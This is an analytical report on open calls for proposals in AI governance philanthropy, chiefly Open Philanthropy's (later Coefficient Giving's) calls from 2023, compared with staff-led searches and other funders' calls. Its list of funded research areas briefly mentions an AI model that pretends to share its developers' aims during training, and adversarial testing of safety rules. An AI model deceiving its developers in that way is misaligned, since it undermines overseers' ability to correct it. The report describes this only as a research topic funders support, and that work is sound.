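# Open calls for proposals in AI governance philanthropy: Open Philanthropy's calls since 2023

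## How Open Philanthropy found governance grantees before and after 2023

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff research causes, look for people and organisations worth supporting, and recommend grants to wealthy donors. One of those causes is AI governance, which covers the laws, policies, standards, company practices and international arrangements that steer how people build and use AI. For years the staff found most of the governance work they supported through their own searches and contacts. From late 2023 Open Philanthropy also invited anyone eligible to apply for AI funding through open calls, usually known among funders as requests for proposals (RFPs). Its main open call on AI governance ran from July 2024 to January 2026.

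### The funder and its donors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and Good Ventures has remained its largest funder. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

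When the organisation changed its name, it also pushed to serve donors other than Good Ventures, who can now pay into a fund for each cause. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), reported that these donors provided about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024. A year later, in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported over $200 million from them, out of a total of more than $1 billion. Berger acknowledged that the public grants database generally left out their money, so it is probably missing some governance grants, and outsiders can't easily tell how many.

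The funder supports a narrower range of work than the term "AI governance" usually covers. It focuses on catastrophe from "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance excluded work that was not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A study of bias in hiring software, for example, would most likely have fallen outside the call, even though it is AI governance in the ordinary sense.

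### How a grant came about without an open call

On a page from around 2023, Open Philanthropy told would-be applicants that it expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking". Each possible grant had one staff member in charge, the investigator, who talked to the potential grantee to understand the basic case, then tried to answer the key questions through further conversations, written materials and interviews with other people. Larger grants got more scrutiny. The investigator then wrote up the case and discussed it with colleagues. If they agreed, Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, typically to a fund held at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

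The current procedure is a more formal version of the same thing. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five usual stages:

1. Strong interest. An investigator identifies a person or organisation, has an initial conversation and sends a short write-up to a manager or another senior colleague. Some funds skip this stage except for large or complex grants.
2. Investigation. The investigator asks what the grantee wants to do, what might go wrong and how the grantee would use grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, and four to six months for complex or multi-year commitments.
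3. Conditional approval. Senior staff read a fuller write-up and decide, often within one or two weeks.
4. Formal approval. An outside funding partner does the legal checks and pays.
5. Evaluation and close. The investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the grant comes up for renewal.

Over 99.5% of the grants that get through conditional approval end in payment, so the decision is effectively made by the third stage. But much of the selection happens before the first stage, depending on whom staff notice. A researcher no investigator has heard of never enters the process and doesn't appear in the records, even as a rejection. This makes the funder's own search hard to assess from outside, because there is no list of candidates to compare with the list of grantees.

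An open call mainly changes this point of entry. According to Coefficient Giving, someone who has submitted a proposal through an open application may go straight to conditional approval, since the proposal supplies much of what an investigator would otherwise have to ask for. After that, the same people approve the grant and the same partners pay it, whichever route the applicant took.

In an early governance grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre with roots at the University of Oxford, and sent the money via another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The money was unrestricted general support, though GovAI planned to spend it on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The very short public write-up from Good Ventures refers readers to earlier write-ups for the pros and cons.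 According to the write-up, a committee's aggregated judgments determined the amount. Open Philanthropy had evidently already formed a settled view of GovAI's kind of work and was deciding how much to give.

Open Philanthropy acted more like a customer with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes. It recommended a contract of $612,185 for research on AI governance, with Luke Muehlhauser as investigator, and expected the results to help inform its own grantmaking strategy on AI policy. Open Philanthropy did not normally publish pages for contracts, but it made an exception for this one. It then recommended a grant of $2,728,319 over two years to expand the research. Good Ventures describes this grant as following support from July 2021, which is presumably the contract. The grant was about four and a half times the size of the contract and went to a group whose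 work the staff had already bought and read. An outsider would have struggled to compete for it, or even to learn that it was available.

### Proposals that nobody asked for

Outsiders could still send Open Philanthropy unsolicited proposals, which are funding requests made outside any open call or invitation, but it discouraged them. It had no formal process for accepting them, might not reply and "almost never" funded one. The wording has softened only slightly since. Coefficient Giving's current guidance, in *Apply for Funding*, is that staff find most opportunities through "proactive research" and rarely fund unsolicited proposals.

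*Our Funding Criteria*, which Coefficient Giving published for its Science and Global Health R&D fund, reports that the funder has historically ended up supporting about 1–2% of the unsolicited proposals it received. That fund pays for biomedical research and keeps a standing form for such proposals, and the figure doesn't cover AI governance or the organisation as a whole. The rate for governance may well have been just as low, but that is a guess based on the phrase "almost never". The figure also isn't a useful baseline for the odds in an open call, where the funder has published what it wants and assigned staff to read the responses.

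### Open calls before 2023

It would be easy to tell this history as a switch: invitation only until 2023, open competition afterwards. Neither half is right.

The page on which Open Philanthropy discouraged unsolicited proposals also listed six programmes that took applications. They offered money for organisers of university student groups, people changing career, new university courses, undergraduate scholarships, translations and outreach projects. The outreach call dated from 2021, when Open Philanthropy also issued an open call for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

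Most of these programmes aimed to bring people into a field, and the alignment call was for technical research. Some could help a person move into governance work, since a career grant might pay for a relevant degree. A think tank that wanted money for policy research had no similar programme to apply to. Berger described the 2024 governance call as the governance team's first.

Open Philanthropy issued two calls in November 2023, before its governance team had issued any. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced them together. Ajeya Cotra managed the funder's grants for technical AI safety research at about that time, and both calls concerned large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One sought benchmarks for LLM agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks of many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of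 tasks on which researchers can score and compare AI systems. The other call sought surveys, experiments and forecasts about the effects of LLMs on the real world. Both calls are relevant to governance because many proposed rules for AI take effect only when a system reaches some level of capability, which someone has to be able to measure.

The table lists the calls from then until early 2025.

| Open call | Opened | Budget or grant range | Closed |
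|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for LLM agents | 10 November 2023 | $300,000–$3 million a grant; $25 million granted in all | By 26 July 2024 |
| Real-world impacts of LLMs | 10 November 2023 | No range given; $2 million granted in all | By 3 May 2024 |
| AI governance | July 2024 | No total given; first grants typically $200,000–$2 million a year | 25 January 2026 |
| Capacity building for AI risks | By 14 August 2024 | No total or range given | Still open in late 2026 |
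| Capability evaluations | By 5 February 2025 | $200,000–$5 million a grant | 1 April 2025 |
| Technical AI safety research | February 2025 | About $40 million over five months; grants typically $50,000–$5 million | 15 April 2025 |

Capacity building means paying for training, fellowships, events and other ways of bringing people into a field and preparing them for it. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* and a separate programme for events and projects on other catastrophic risks together replaced the 2021 outreach call, the earliest predecessor of any call in the table. Eli Rose and Asya Bergal, two members of the team responsible, had posted the text under the same title on the forum LessWrong by 14 August 2024.

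The call on capability evaluations was also a successor. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, and the term covers the tasks, the test conditions and the scoring. The table's grant range and deadline come from Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*.

### The reasons the funder gave

In most of these cases the funder explained why it wanted the work done, but it seldom explained why it was asking the public for proposals when its staff could have looked for grantees themselves.

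Coefficient Giving justified the benchmark call by arguing that experts disagreed sharply about how soon AI agents might outperform human professionals. It said existing benchmarks could not settle the matter because almost none measured how far an agent could get on the difficult, open-ended tasks that make up most professions. The companion call rested on the same disagreement. In Coefficient Giving's *[Closed] Request for Proposals*, staff wrote that the right approach to policy and safety depended on what these systems would do in the near term. They also warned that they were more likely to reject proposals to this broader call, because they expected the quality to vary more. That may help explain why the broader call closed after $2 million in grants and the benchmark call after $25 million, though the funder did not give a reason for the gap.

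By the time of the evaluations call, governments and companies were starting to rely on tests of dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* argued that the tests were too immature for that role. Testers had already used several benchmarks from the 2023 call on leading models before release. This was a good reason to fund more benchmarks and some evidence that an open call could produce useful ones, although staff did not present it as an argument for open calls.

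The funder explained why it wanted the governance call to reduce catastrophic risk, but not why it made the call open. Staff described the call as a new initiative and said they were uncertain how many people would apply. Coefficient Giving mentioned that more than 20 other philanthropists wanted to hear about grants it recommended. Having more proposals to show those donors would have been a sensible reason for an open call, but the funder did not say it was one. The funder also stated the purpose of the capacity-building call without explaining why it was open.

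The technical AI safety call is the exception. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* was "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was for funding in AI safety research. An open call suits that purpose because staff who search only among people they know will learn little about demand elsewhere. Coefficient Giving asked applicants to have a low bar for submitting a first form and welcomed researchers who had barely thought about the topics before.

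It was also a way to spend faster. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In retrospect, Berger thought that was too slow, and he blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants. Spending $40 million in five months would be nearly double the 2024 rate.

With its technical advisors, the funder drew up a list of 21 research areas in five clusters:

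- adversarial testing, in which one team tries to make a system break the safety rules that another team has built into it
- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims during training
- transparency, meaning attempts to predict or change what a model does from its internal workings
- theory that might justify trust in a model without an understanding of all its details
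- alternative approaches, among them new ideas for aligning AI far more capable than humans

Staff marked eight of the areas as favourites and warned of a high bar for three others. They said the list leaned towards areas their evaluators already knew. The call therefore limited what people could propose more than who could apply, although staff expected to fund some work outside the list. Grants could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation.

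### Invited grants after 2023

The funder continued to search for grantees itself while it ran open calls. Berger reported that in the year of the first call, the governance team also continued to support a broad range of work on national policy, company self-governance and international coordination. Coefficient Giving advised previous grantees to contact the investigator of their latest grant directly, so they did not normally need the call.

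The mix seems to have differed a lot between teams. The technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on agent benchmarks, the subject of a single open call. That is about half of the $50 million Berger reported for technical research that year, if his figure includes it. For governance, the clearest comparison comes from 2026, when Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser, who investigated the Rethink Priorities contract, recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the grant as an example of the funder's larger ambitions. It comes to almost $23 million a year, while the governance call's usual ceiling for a new grantee was $2 million a year. Some gap between a renewal and a first grant is to be expected, but this one shows how much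 money an established grantee can receive.

Grantmaking has also become faster. A typical AI grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute.

In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed the governance call and moved more staff time to its own search for grantees. It still uses open calls elsewhere. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to propose new AI safety organisations. Staff explained in Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders were not receiving promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to see. The project also uses talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and more direct outreach by staff, according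 to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*.

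## Choosing between an open call and the funder's own search

A funder can invite proposals from the public or have its staff look for grantees. Most large funders do some of both, so in practice they are deciding how to divide staff time and money between the two. The right split depends a lot on how well the staff already know the field and how much work a call would demand from applicants who don't get funded.

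### What an open call can add

The main argument for an open call is that staff can't approach people they have never heard of. One Open Philanthropy team, which supports organisations that raise money for cost-effective charities, had mostly approached promising organisations itself until it held its first open call in 2025. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) reports that the team received 40 applications, about as many as it had predicted, and that several came from new initiatives staff had not known about. About half the applications reached a second stage, and 11 organisations received $1,565,333 between them.

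Basnak concluded that the call had been very helpful, partly because staff could compare initiatives and see the field as a whole. It is less clear how much of the money went to newcomers, because Basnak does not say which grantees staff already knew. The grantees range from Charity Navigator, a well-known American charity rater, to a volunteer project in Poland that raises money through Instagram influencers.

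MacKenzie Scott, an American billionaire who has given away more than most large foundations, tried an open call for a similar reason. Fortune (2022) reported that her organisation, Yield Giving, wanted "an additional pathway for information about organizations to reach us". Scott planned to continue her own search alongside the call. MacArthur Foundation's *Lever for Change* goes further, praising the foundation's affiliate of the same name for encouraging donors to move away from invitation-only giving. The affiliate runs open calls on behalf of donors, so it has an obvious interest in that view.

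An open call can also show how much demand there is for funding, which was one purpose of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety call. African Collaborative, which funds African-led organisations, received 849 applications and could make only ten grants. Its staff wrote in *Lessons Learned From Our Open Application System* that the shortage of funding was deeper and wider than they had ever imagined. But the number of applications mostly measures how many people want money, and a funder still has to read the proposals to find out how many are worth supporting.

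An open call also makes the funder's priorities public. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, based its 2026 trustworthy AI call on a detailed research agenda. It told applicants that their proposals should clearly advance the agenda's aims but need not match any question word for word. Researchers can use such an agenda to plan their work even if they never apply, and other funders can see what Schmidt Sciences is likely to cover.

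An open call works only if the right people hear about it. A funder that announces one only on its own website and on forums its grantees read will probably receive applications from much the same people its staff would have contacted.

### What the funder's own search can do better

Staff who search for grantees themselves can identify a missing project and look for someone to take it on. With an open call, they have to hope that somebody proposes it. Coefficient Giving's staff had this problem in mind when they launched Project Tailwind.

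A search also wastes less of nonprofits' time. Fortune (2024) reported that MacKenzie Scott's team had chosen recipients without an application process since 2019. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Four Big Takeaways from MacKenzie Scott's Open Call Grant Drop*, a nonprofit's leader usually gets an unexpected phone call, then has a follow-up conversation or two before receiving a large unrestricted gift. An organisation that Scott's team considers and rejects loses nothing and may never know it was considered. By contrast, Shaady Salehi, who directed the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the effort and waiting in Lever for Change's competitions can distract nonprofits from their ordinary work.

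A Coefficient Giving investigation takes more of applicants' time than some open calls do. But an investigator is already strongly interested by the time it begins, so much less of their work is wasted.

Some evidence suggests that a quiet search can find organisations that use money well. In a three-year study of nonprofits that Scott's team had chosen this way, the Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed 813 nonprofit leaders and compared recipients' tax filings with those of similar organisations that had received no gift. It concluded that the gifts had a sustained impact. However, this is mostly evidence about large unrestricted gifts. The comparison organisations were not ones that an open call would have selected, so the study can't show which method picks better.

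The funder's own search also suits grants that need secrecy or speed. Open Philanthropy had a policy of funding an outstanding opportunity without discussing it publicly if disclosure would do much more harm than good, although it set a high bar for this. An open call makes its topic public, even if the funder keeps the applications private. If a new law is going to committee in three weeks, staff have no time to advertise a call, wait for proposals and compare them.

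The usual objection to a funder's own search is that staff keep finding the same people. Open Philanthropy's critics share this worry, and researchers who see merit in scouting also warn that it can favour people who are already well funded and create new barriers for underrepresented groups. But a search can also reach new organisations, and the balance can change from year to year even for one donor. Panorama Global, a nonprofit that tracks MacKenzie Scott's giving, found that only 18% of her grants in December 2024 went to earlier grantees, in a round separate from her open call. A year later the share was 65%.

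### How competing for grants can use up their value

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) makes a case against open competition for research grants, using a mathematical model based on the economic theory of contests. In most contests, the organiser wants the entries, as when a company runs a programming competition to get programs. A research funder wants the research and has little use for the proposals, so the time applicants spend on them is largely wasted.

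The model works like this:

1. Each researcher has an idea for a project of value *v*. The funder can't observe *v* and has to judge the proposal.
2. The researcher chooses how strong to make the proposal, *x*. A stronger proposal takes more time away from research, at a cost of *c*(*v*, *x*). A given strength costs less to reach with a good idea than with a poor one, which is why proposals tell the funder anything.
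3. The funder ranks the proposals and pays for the best ones, up to a fixed share *p* of all the researchers who might compete.
4. A winner gains the value of the project, *v*, plus any private reward, *v*₀, such as a promotion. Everyone who writes a proposal recovers a fraction *k* of the cost, because writing sharpens ideas.
5. Each researcher picks the strength that maximises (*v*₀ + *v*) × η(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*), where η(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins. That chance depends on what everyone else submits, so the model looks for an equilibrium in which nobody gains by writing a stronger or weaker proposal.

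Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers make no mistakes and there is money for ten projects. The researcher with the eleventh-best idea would put in effort worth almost as much as the project itself if the resulting proposal took tenth place. To keep tenth place, the researcher with the tenth-best idea has to write a proposal so strong that matching it would take the eleventh more effort than the project is worth. In a large field these two ideas are worth nearly the same, so the tenth researcher also puts in effort worth almost as much as the project. All the winners write equally strong proposals, and everyone below the cut-off doesn't apply.

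Researchers with the very best ideas still benefit overall, because their projects are more valuable and their proposals take them less effort. If there are many awards, many winners are in this position. But as the number of awards falls, the cut-off rises towards the best idea in the field, until every winner is close to it and gains little after subtracting the effort of applying. In the limit of a single award among very many researchers, the wasted effort equals the value of the research, so science is no better off than if the funder had made no grant.

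Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with a field in which weak ideas are common and strong ones rare. With perfect reviewers and no private rewards, their formulas give these results:

| Share of researchers who win | Waste as a share of the value of the funded research |
|---|---|
| 45% | 58% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 1% | 95% |

These figures do not depend on what fraction of their effort writers recover. If writing a proposal is more useful in itself, researchers write stronger proposals until the effort they do not recover is the same as before.

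Private rewards for winning increase the effort wasted on proposals. A researcher who needs a grant for promotion will work harder on the proposal, but the funder gets no better research. The same is presumably true of a small think tank that will have to close without the grant, since its survival is worth more to its staff than to the funder. When few applicants can win, the programme can do more harm than good.

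Reviewers' mistakes help by reducing what applicants gain from polishing. If reviewers can't reliably tell an excellent proposal from a very good one, top applicants stop polishing sooner. Lotteries also reduce this gain. In the model, drawing winners at random from the best 45% of proposals is as efficient as a competition in which 45% win, however few winners the funder draws. But the average winning project is weaker. In 2019, Gross and Bergstrom knew of no direct comparison with real data. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, a study of a German funding line, has since provided some evidence. It links a lottery to lower estimated costs as well as to more female representation.

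How far should a philanthropic funder rely on the model? The numbers in the table come from an invented distribution, so only their direction means much. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Extra effort improves an applicant's ranking. If reviewers ignored polish, applicants would have less reason to supply it.
- Applicants know roughly what it takes to win. The model therefore fits long-running programmes best, and a first call much less well.
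- The set of ideas stays the same whatever method the funder uses. This leaves out the main argument for an open call, which is that good ideas may come from people the funder would otherwise miss.

Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge the last two limits, and also leave out the cost of running a competition. They compare competitions mainly with lotteries, not with a staff search that overlooks half the field. So the model shows that an open call can take applicants a lot of work, but not that the funder's own search would have done better.

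If the prize and the odds determine how hard people work, as in the model, the popular remedy of a shorter form won't save effort, because applicants will put the same work into fewer pages. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of an application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012, found no meaningful drop in total workload and later abandoned it. Gross and Bergstrom, who cite both cases, call them anecdotes, and both come from programmes on which scientists' careers depended. A short form may save more effort in a new call where applicants have other sources of money.

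### Yield Giving's open call

Scott's open call is a useful case because it was very large and much is known about how it worked. In March 2023 Yield Giving promised $1 million each to 250 American nonprofits that help people facing discrimination or other disadvantages. Lever for Change ran the process and received 6,353 applications. A year later Scott gave $2 million to each of 279 organisations and $1 million to each of another 82, totalling $640 million. About 5.7% of applicants received a grant.

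According to Lever for Change, applicants to the Yield Giving Open Call needed an annual budget of $1 million to $5 million in at least two of the previous four years. Panorama Global's *Analyzing MacKenzie Scott’s Yield Giving Open Call* estimates that only about 5% of American nonprofits have budgets of that size. The rule drew complaints, and Lever for Change's *Competition As a Tool for Equitable Grantmaking* defended it on the grounds that staff could process only so many applications for a limited number of grants.

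To find applicants, Lever for Change asked hundreds of community foundations to spread the word, paid for media placements and held webinars. Its chief executive, Cecilia Conrad, said in Inside Philanthropy's *A Look Under the Hood of MacKenzie Scott's Yield Giving Open Call* that the three-month application window gave staff time to spot regions sending few applications. Staff had also used a database of nonprofits' tax filings to estimate how many organisations were eligible, and came close to predicting the number that applied.

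Staff first checked eligibility. Each remaining applicant then scored at least five others on equity focus, track record, community leadership and team capacity, and received $500 for doing so. Five members of an outside panel then reviewed each of the top 1,000 applications. NonProfit PRO puts the panel at 454 people, while Inside Philanthropy says only that there were over 300. Scott's team made the final choice after further checks. Applicants could see their scores and anonymous comments, which many said they valued, but the reviews depended on the judgment and biases of a very large number of people.

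Inside Philanthropy estimates that applicants needed ten hours to apply and two and a half to review others. At ten hours each, the applications took about 64,000 hours in all. Even at $100 an hour, that is $6.4 million, or 1% of the money awarded, far less than the waste in the model. The ten-hour figure may be too low, since it was partly what organisers told people to expect, but it would have to be 50 times too low for the cost to reach half the value of the gifts. More likely, the cost was low because this was the first call of its kind, so nobody had learned what a winning application looked like, and because the form asked about an organisation's existing work, which its staff could describe without inventing a new project. If Scott repeated the call every year, applicants would probably spend more time on it.

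Applicants weighed the prize against the odds, as the model assumes. Gina Stovall of EnviroVoters, an environmental group that won $1 million, told Inside Philanthropy that the group rarely uses scarce resources on open calls because they often feel like a long shot. It applied this time because the money was unrestricted and had no reporting requirements.

All the winners were new to Scott, but only because Yield Giving barred its earlier grantees (Inside Philanthropy, *MacKenzie Scott's Open Call Is Live. Here's What You Need to Know*). A Lever for Change survey gives a better indication of whether the call reached new organizations. In it, 61% of applicants said they had never received a single grant of $1 million. That figure covers applicants rather than winners, and the budget limits would have raised it regardless of outreach.

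The winners also differed somewhat from Scott's earlier grantees. Panorama Global found that 74% worked on equity and justice, up from 55%, and that 35% worked in the American West, up from 25%. The share in the South fell from 38% to 27%, and the Midwest remained underrepresented. The increase in equity and justice work follows from the call's stated purpose. The regional changes are harder to explain, and they suggest that an open call has geographical biases of its own.

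### Open calls by other AI funders

Several AI safety funders have published enough about their calls to allow a comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manages the AI Safety Fund with money from those companies and several philanthropists. In late 2024 the fund issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 of over 100 proposals won a total of more than $5 million. The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It has not said how it will choose them, but a funder has less to discover through an open call when its purpose is narrower.

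The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run two larger calls. One sought ways to protect infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications for 20 seed grants of up to £200,000. The other, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with backing from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them.

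| Open call | Applications | Awards | Money | Who could apply or won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield Giving, 2023–24 | 6,353 | 361 | $640 million | US nonprofits with budgets of $1–5 million and no earlier gift from Scott |
| AI Safety Fund, 2024–25 | Over 100 | 11 | Over $5 million | Winners included universities, nonprofits and companies |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20 | Up to £200,000 each | Universities, businesses and nonprofits in the UK and abroad |
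| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Over 800 | 60 | £27 million | Researchers in any discipline, from any of many countries |

In all four calls, roughly 6% to 11% of applicants won a grant. But in the Alignment Project, 59% of those who wrote a full proposal got one, so about 700 unsuccessful applicants never had to write a full proposal. Screening applicants with a first form looks like a good way to limit wasted effort, unless they put as much work into that form as they would have put into a full proposal, which seems to have happened at the National Science Foundation.

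The Alignment Project also seems to have reached well beyond the usual AI safety organisations. Its grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They also include LawZero, the nonprofit of Yoshua Bengio, who was already established in the field. AISI has not reported how many of the 60 teams were new to alignment research. It first promised another round for the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme that year unlikely.

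Two calls that closed in October 2026 are closer to governance, though their funders published no application counts with them. Humanity AI (2026), a $500 million initiative of ten American foundations, offered $10 million for projects in which workers, artists, students or teachers help decide how AI is used. It said it wanted applicants who had not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) set grants at $75,000 to $1 million and required a US charity to lead or sponsor each project. The call accounts for 2% of the initiative's money, so even a funder that wants newcomers is keeping most of its budget for grants made in other ways.

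The other call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, concerned what countries besides the United States and China can do to make AI development safer. It offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The foundation expected applicants with a project in mind to complete the first form in under an hour, and it aimed to make final decisions within eight weeks. Yield Giving took about nine months, but an open call can be much faster with fewer applications and simpler reviews.

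### Regrantors and panels of recommenders

A funder that wants to reach beyond its own staff's contacts can delegate money to regrantors instead of opening a call. Regrantors are people outside the funder's staff who each get a budget and choose grantees. Each still relies on their own contacts, but ten regrantors in different places will know many more people than one team. They can also act quickly, and applicants may need to write very little. Gross and Bergstrom suggest something similar within a funding agency, with programme officers given discretion to scout for promising researchers.

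Regrantors may favour friends or people who resemble them, and a second person rarely reviews a small grant. A funder can limit the damage by keeping budgets small and requiring regrantors to disclose conflicts of interest, but it can do little for someone whom no regrantor knows.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes open applications and delegates the judging. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a round in which six "recommenders" assessed applications on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who is SFF's largest funder, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. For each applicant, each recommender stated how valuable a little more money would be at each level of funding. Software then went through the recommenders in turn, allocating some money according to each one's priorities. The recommenders discussed the results, revised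 their figures and ran the software again. The funders decided how much weight to give each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

SFF's system favours applicants who excite at least one recommender. It may well fund an odd proposal that one expert loves and five find dull, which a committee that averaged its members' scores might reject. One recommender's mistake can also get funded more easily. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant they thought was bad, but nobody did so in this round.

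SFF also makes "Speculation Grants", which pay some applicants before the panel finishes. These faster grants can be larger than what reviewers later recommend. A training programme for AI alignment researchers, now known as MATS, received an early grant of $885,000 and kept all of it, although the panel and a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants later recommended a combined total of about $346,000.

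The SFF round and Lightspeed Grants together distributed $21.29 million, including the early grants, and many of the recipients were individuals with small projects. The Future of Life Institute's money in the published list went to just four organisations, three of which work on policy. Some organisations were funded both by SFF and through an ordinary open call. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio all appear in SFF's 2023 list and are three of the 11 winners in the AI Safety Fund's later round.

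### When each method does better

An open call is most useful when many different projects would be acceptable and staff suspect they know only part of the field. The funder also needs enough money to support a fair share of the good proposals and enough staff to read every proposal it receives. If it can't advertise the call beyond its own circle, it loses most of the benefit but still has to read the proposals.

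The funder's own search works better when only a handful of people could do the job, when the matter is secret or urgent, or when an existing grantee needs a renewal. It also makes sense when reading applications would take time from the people who are best at finding grantees. Coefficient Giving made roughly that choice when it closed its governance call in January 2026.

One reason for a funder to run its own search in AI governance is that policy work often depends on a person's reputation with officials, which staff can probably judge better from references than from a form. But a search through existing contacts will miss many lawyers, former civil servants and security experts who have never met an AI safety funder and may be very capable.

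Before opening a call, a funder can estimate how much time applicants will spend on it by predicting how many will apply, as Lever for Change did, and how long each application will take. Suppose the funder has $2 million and expects 400 applicants to spend 30 hours each. That is about $170 in grants for every hour of applicants' work, and the winners will need most of that money for their projects. Yield Giving's figure was about $10,000 an hour. At $170, the funder should probably narrow the call, ask for less work or have its staff search instead.

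A funder can't estimate through desk research alone how many good applicants its staff have overlooked. A small trial call is a way to find out that takes fairly few resources. Basnak's team discovered several initiatives it had missed among only 40 applications.

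## Setting the topics: the governance and capacity-building calls

If a funder sets very narrow topics for an open call, staff mostly get back ideas they already had, but if the topics are very broad, applicants can't tell what has a chance and staff have to read many hopeless proposals. For its July 2024 governance call, Open Philanthropy chose six broad subject areas and let anyone apply, including people at universities, nonprofits and companies and those working alone. Its one strict condition was that the work had to bear on catastrophic risk from AI. A separate call covered capacity building, and the two overlapped enough that some applicants had to work out which one to answer.

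### The six subject areas

Technical AI governance is engineering and scientific work that makes governance measures possible or better informed. Coefficient Giving was interested in controls on the computing power used to train AI, security standards for developers, and protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It also wanted ways for companies to be open about their systems without exposing private data. One of its examples of useful research was *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report on building controls into AI chips. Hardware engineers could have applied for funding to build a prototype of such a control and pay other engineers to try to break it.

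Under policy development, staff asked for government policies detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out. They thought many promising ideas were not yet at that stage. A suitable project might take the idea of licensing developers of the most powerful models and draft rules on which developers need a licence, which agency grants it and how a company can appeal. Staff were also open to research showing that a policy was unfeasible or unwise, so a study arguing that licences would never work could have qualified too.

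Frontier company policy concerns what the companies building the most advanced AI could do to reduce risks, voluntarily or because a law requires it. Staff mentioned "if-then commitments", in which a company promises that if its model turns out to have some dangerous ability, it will add certain safeguards or stop. Because such a promise is worth little if nobody can check it, a former financial auditor could have proposed a manual for outside auditors explaining which records to request, which employees to interview and when to tell a regulator about a broken promise.

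For international AI governance, staff wanted ways to reach broad agreements and improve cooperation among the most important states. An agreement between the United States and China would need some way to check compliance, and neither country would readily trust the other's inspectors. Researchers could have worked out whether a third country might do the inspections and how much access it would need. Astralis Foundation later listed neutral verification in its own call as one possible role for other countries.

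The law area covered existing law and new legal frameworks, on issues including liability and antitrust. For example, a competition lawyer might have studied whether rival companies could agree to delay a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law and, if not, what exemption they would need.

Strategic analysis and threat modelling is the most abstract of the six. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could come about. Staff also wanted forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive and how quickly it might improve afterwards. A good project would take a threat model in which terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, break it into steps, and ask experienced biologists which steps AI would actually make easier.

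These six areas overlap a lot. A proposal on liability could fall under law or policy development, and also under frontier company policy if it dealt mainly with the leading companies. Coefficient Giving let applicants cover several areas at once and was willing to consider exceptional work outside the six, so the list excluded very little. It also gave applicants little idea of what staff wanted most, unlike the later technical AI safety call, in which staff marked their favourite topics.

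That may have been a weakness. In a Coefficient Giving post on 1 December 2025, when the governance call had been open for well over a year, Luke Muehlhauser blamed gaps in the field mainly on a lack of promising applications. The gaps included policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, which are documents setting out how a developer wants its model to behave. Both seem to fit the call easily. Staff could have named such gaps in the call, at the risk of getting more proposals written to please them. But it is also possible that applicants knew about the gaps and few people could fill them.

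### The catastrophic-risk boundary

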